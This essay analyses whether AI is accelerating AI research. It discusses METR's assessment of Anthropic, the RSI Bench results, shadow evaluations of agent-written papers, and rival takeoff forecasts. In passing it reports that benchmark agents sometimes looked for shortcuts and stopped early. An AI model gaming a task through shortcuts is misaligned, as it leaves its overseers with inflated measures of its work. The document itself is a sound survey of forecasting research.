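If 90% of a project's work can be split among agents, ten agents make the project 5.3 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast, but no number can make it more than ten times as fast. A researcher may benefit greatly from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas, and Salvaggio argues that agents with the same training converge unless something adds variety.

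Finally, people decide who gets the chips. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to hand research computing worth billions of dollars entirely to AI models.

Amdahl's law sets a fixed limit on the speed-up only while the sequential part stays the same. If that part consists of a few senior researchers' decisions, and AI learns to make them well and quickly, the limit rises until experiments become the bottleneck. A company could also loosen management's control over chips if its models proved trustworthy or its competitors were catching up. Lambert's stronger point is that optimising one number is a different skill from choosing what to optimise, and several later experiments have tested this.

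If Reed is right, deployment would limit the speed of takeoff. The AI in the sealed data centre might quickly become superhuman at code, mathematics and its own tests, but it would gain skill at other work only as businesses adopted AI and recorded what happened. Superintelligence would arrive one field at a time, at a rate set mainly by customers, regulators and managers. Automating AI research would make much less difference to that rate, and the economy would change greatly before general superintelligence arrived.

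### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of how far the loop has progressed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data.

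METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The public estimate comes from an internal index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

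METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic had seen signs that it might soon be able to.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material, both of which would have been especially useful for estimating *r*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential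 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

Some forecasters changed their minds quickly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known fast-takeoff scenario. They now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would prefer having such a system and no human researchers to having the world's best human researchers and no AI.

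*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong comment thread still active in November 2026, offers another explanation of the same data. In it, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores changed in a similar way in late 2025. Each company has had one speed-up, with roughly steady progress before and after, so Anthropic may simply have gained from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

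A better training method can raise the speed of progress once, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that the scores also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone does not fit, so this reading still implies some acceleration, but less than METR's central estimate.

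Salvaggio objects that the measures behind the estimate typically use tasks whose answers software can check, which is where reinforcement learning helps most. METR itself limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. METR's assessment also can't show what would happen in a closed system, because Anthropic kept adding chips, data and users throughout the period.

According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a software intelligence explosion needs better AI to supply more research labour, more labour to raise total research effort even without more computing power, and more effort to produce better AI. Davidson now thinks the first of these links is much stronger than he had believed, the second slightly stronger and the third a bit stronger.

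Limited computing would matter at the second link. Anthropic's speed-up counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless computing also grows faster. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing will cap progress at several times today's pace. He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but is still uncertain. Even without one, he expects automating AI research to make progress much faster.

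### How well AI does AI research

A more direct test is to give AI systems research problems. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data and designing a network. Each agent starts with a working solution and may run experiments using up to 12 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. A hidden test then measures how far the agent has closed the gap between the starting score and the best possible score. If the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the remaining 89 points, or 71%.

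The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, but they also report rapid progress. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

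The pretraining result may be better than it looks. The best possible score on a task can be one that nobody could reach, such as zero loss, which would require a model to predict text perfectly. Measured against zero loss, an agent that lowered the loss from 3.3 to 3.1 would make a substantial improvement but close only 6% of the gap. The 29.7% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how a skilled researcher would do on the same budget. The low pretraining scores are still relevant to a closed system, because more efficient pretraining is one of the main ways it could get more from its corpus.

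These tasks specify what to improve, but in the test with unpublished NeurIPS papers, agents had to decide this for themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on a paper's research question without seeing the paper. For each of two papers, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, additional computing for experiments and web access.

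The human authors reviewed both of the agents' papers and rejected them, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts dozens of times, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

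Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach.

More recent evidence suggests that the weakness has continued. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's updated tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI for METR's own researchers, who judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their coding performance continued to improve exponentially.

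Lambert described this pattern, and Davidson expects the same shortage of coverage before the explosion. They disagree about whether it will last. If models lack judgement because few records of good judgement exist, companies could record their researchers at work, which would bring in new data from outside. A closed system would have to learn from the outcomes of its own projects. That may be possible for a project that takes a day, but it would be slow for a research programme that takes months to succeed or fail.

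### The takeoff each view predicts

These forecasts differ about progress inside the data centre and about how quickly it spreads to other work:

| View | Progress in AI research | Spread to other work | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's explosion | Steps keep getting shorter, and data problems at most about double the total time | Most work in competitive industries within about a year | Equal advances take less and less time on the same chips |
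| Limited computing | Faster for a while, then held back by experiments | Depends partly on how quickly companies add chips | Extra AI researchers stop helping until they get more chips |
| Lambert's friction | Roughly linear | Large changes in many jobs, but no sudden jump | Gains on single measures don't carry over to open-ended research |
| Reed's deployment limit | Fast on code and on the system's own tests | One field at a time, over many years | Skill in a field improves only after companies collect data from it |

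Benchmark scores from companies that keep adding chips and data can't show which of these views is right. A company could test them by giving a team of AI researchers a fixed corpus and a fixed number of chips for a year, and recording how long each successive 10% gain in training efficiency took. It would support Davidson if the gains came faster over time, and suggest that *r* is below 1 or that the handicap is growing if they came more slowly. A second team with the same AI researchers and twice as many chips would show how much computing affected these times. Experts could test Lambert's explanation by grading the projects that the team chose for itself, as in the shadow evaluations, and comparing each generation of models with the one before.

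None of this would settle the dispute with Reed, who could accept that the data centre becomes extremely good at AI research. To settle it, the company would apply the learning algorithm the team had produced to several jobs whose data had played no part in its development, such as running a warehouse or negotiating supply contracts. If a few months of recordings were enough to match experienced staff, most of the delay Reed expects would disappear. If each job still needed years of trial and error, AI research could accelerate greatly without causing a fast takeoff in the wider economy.
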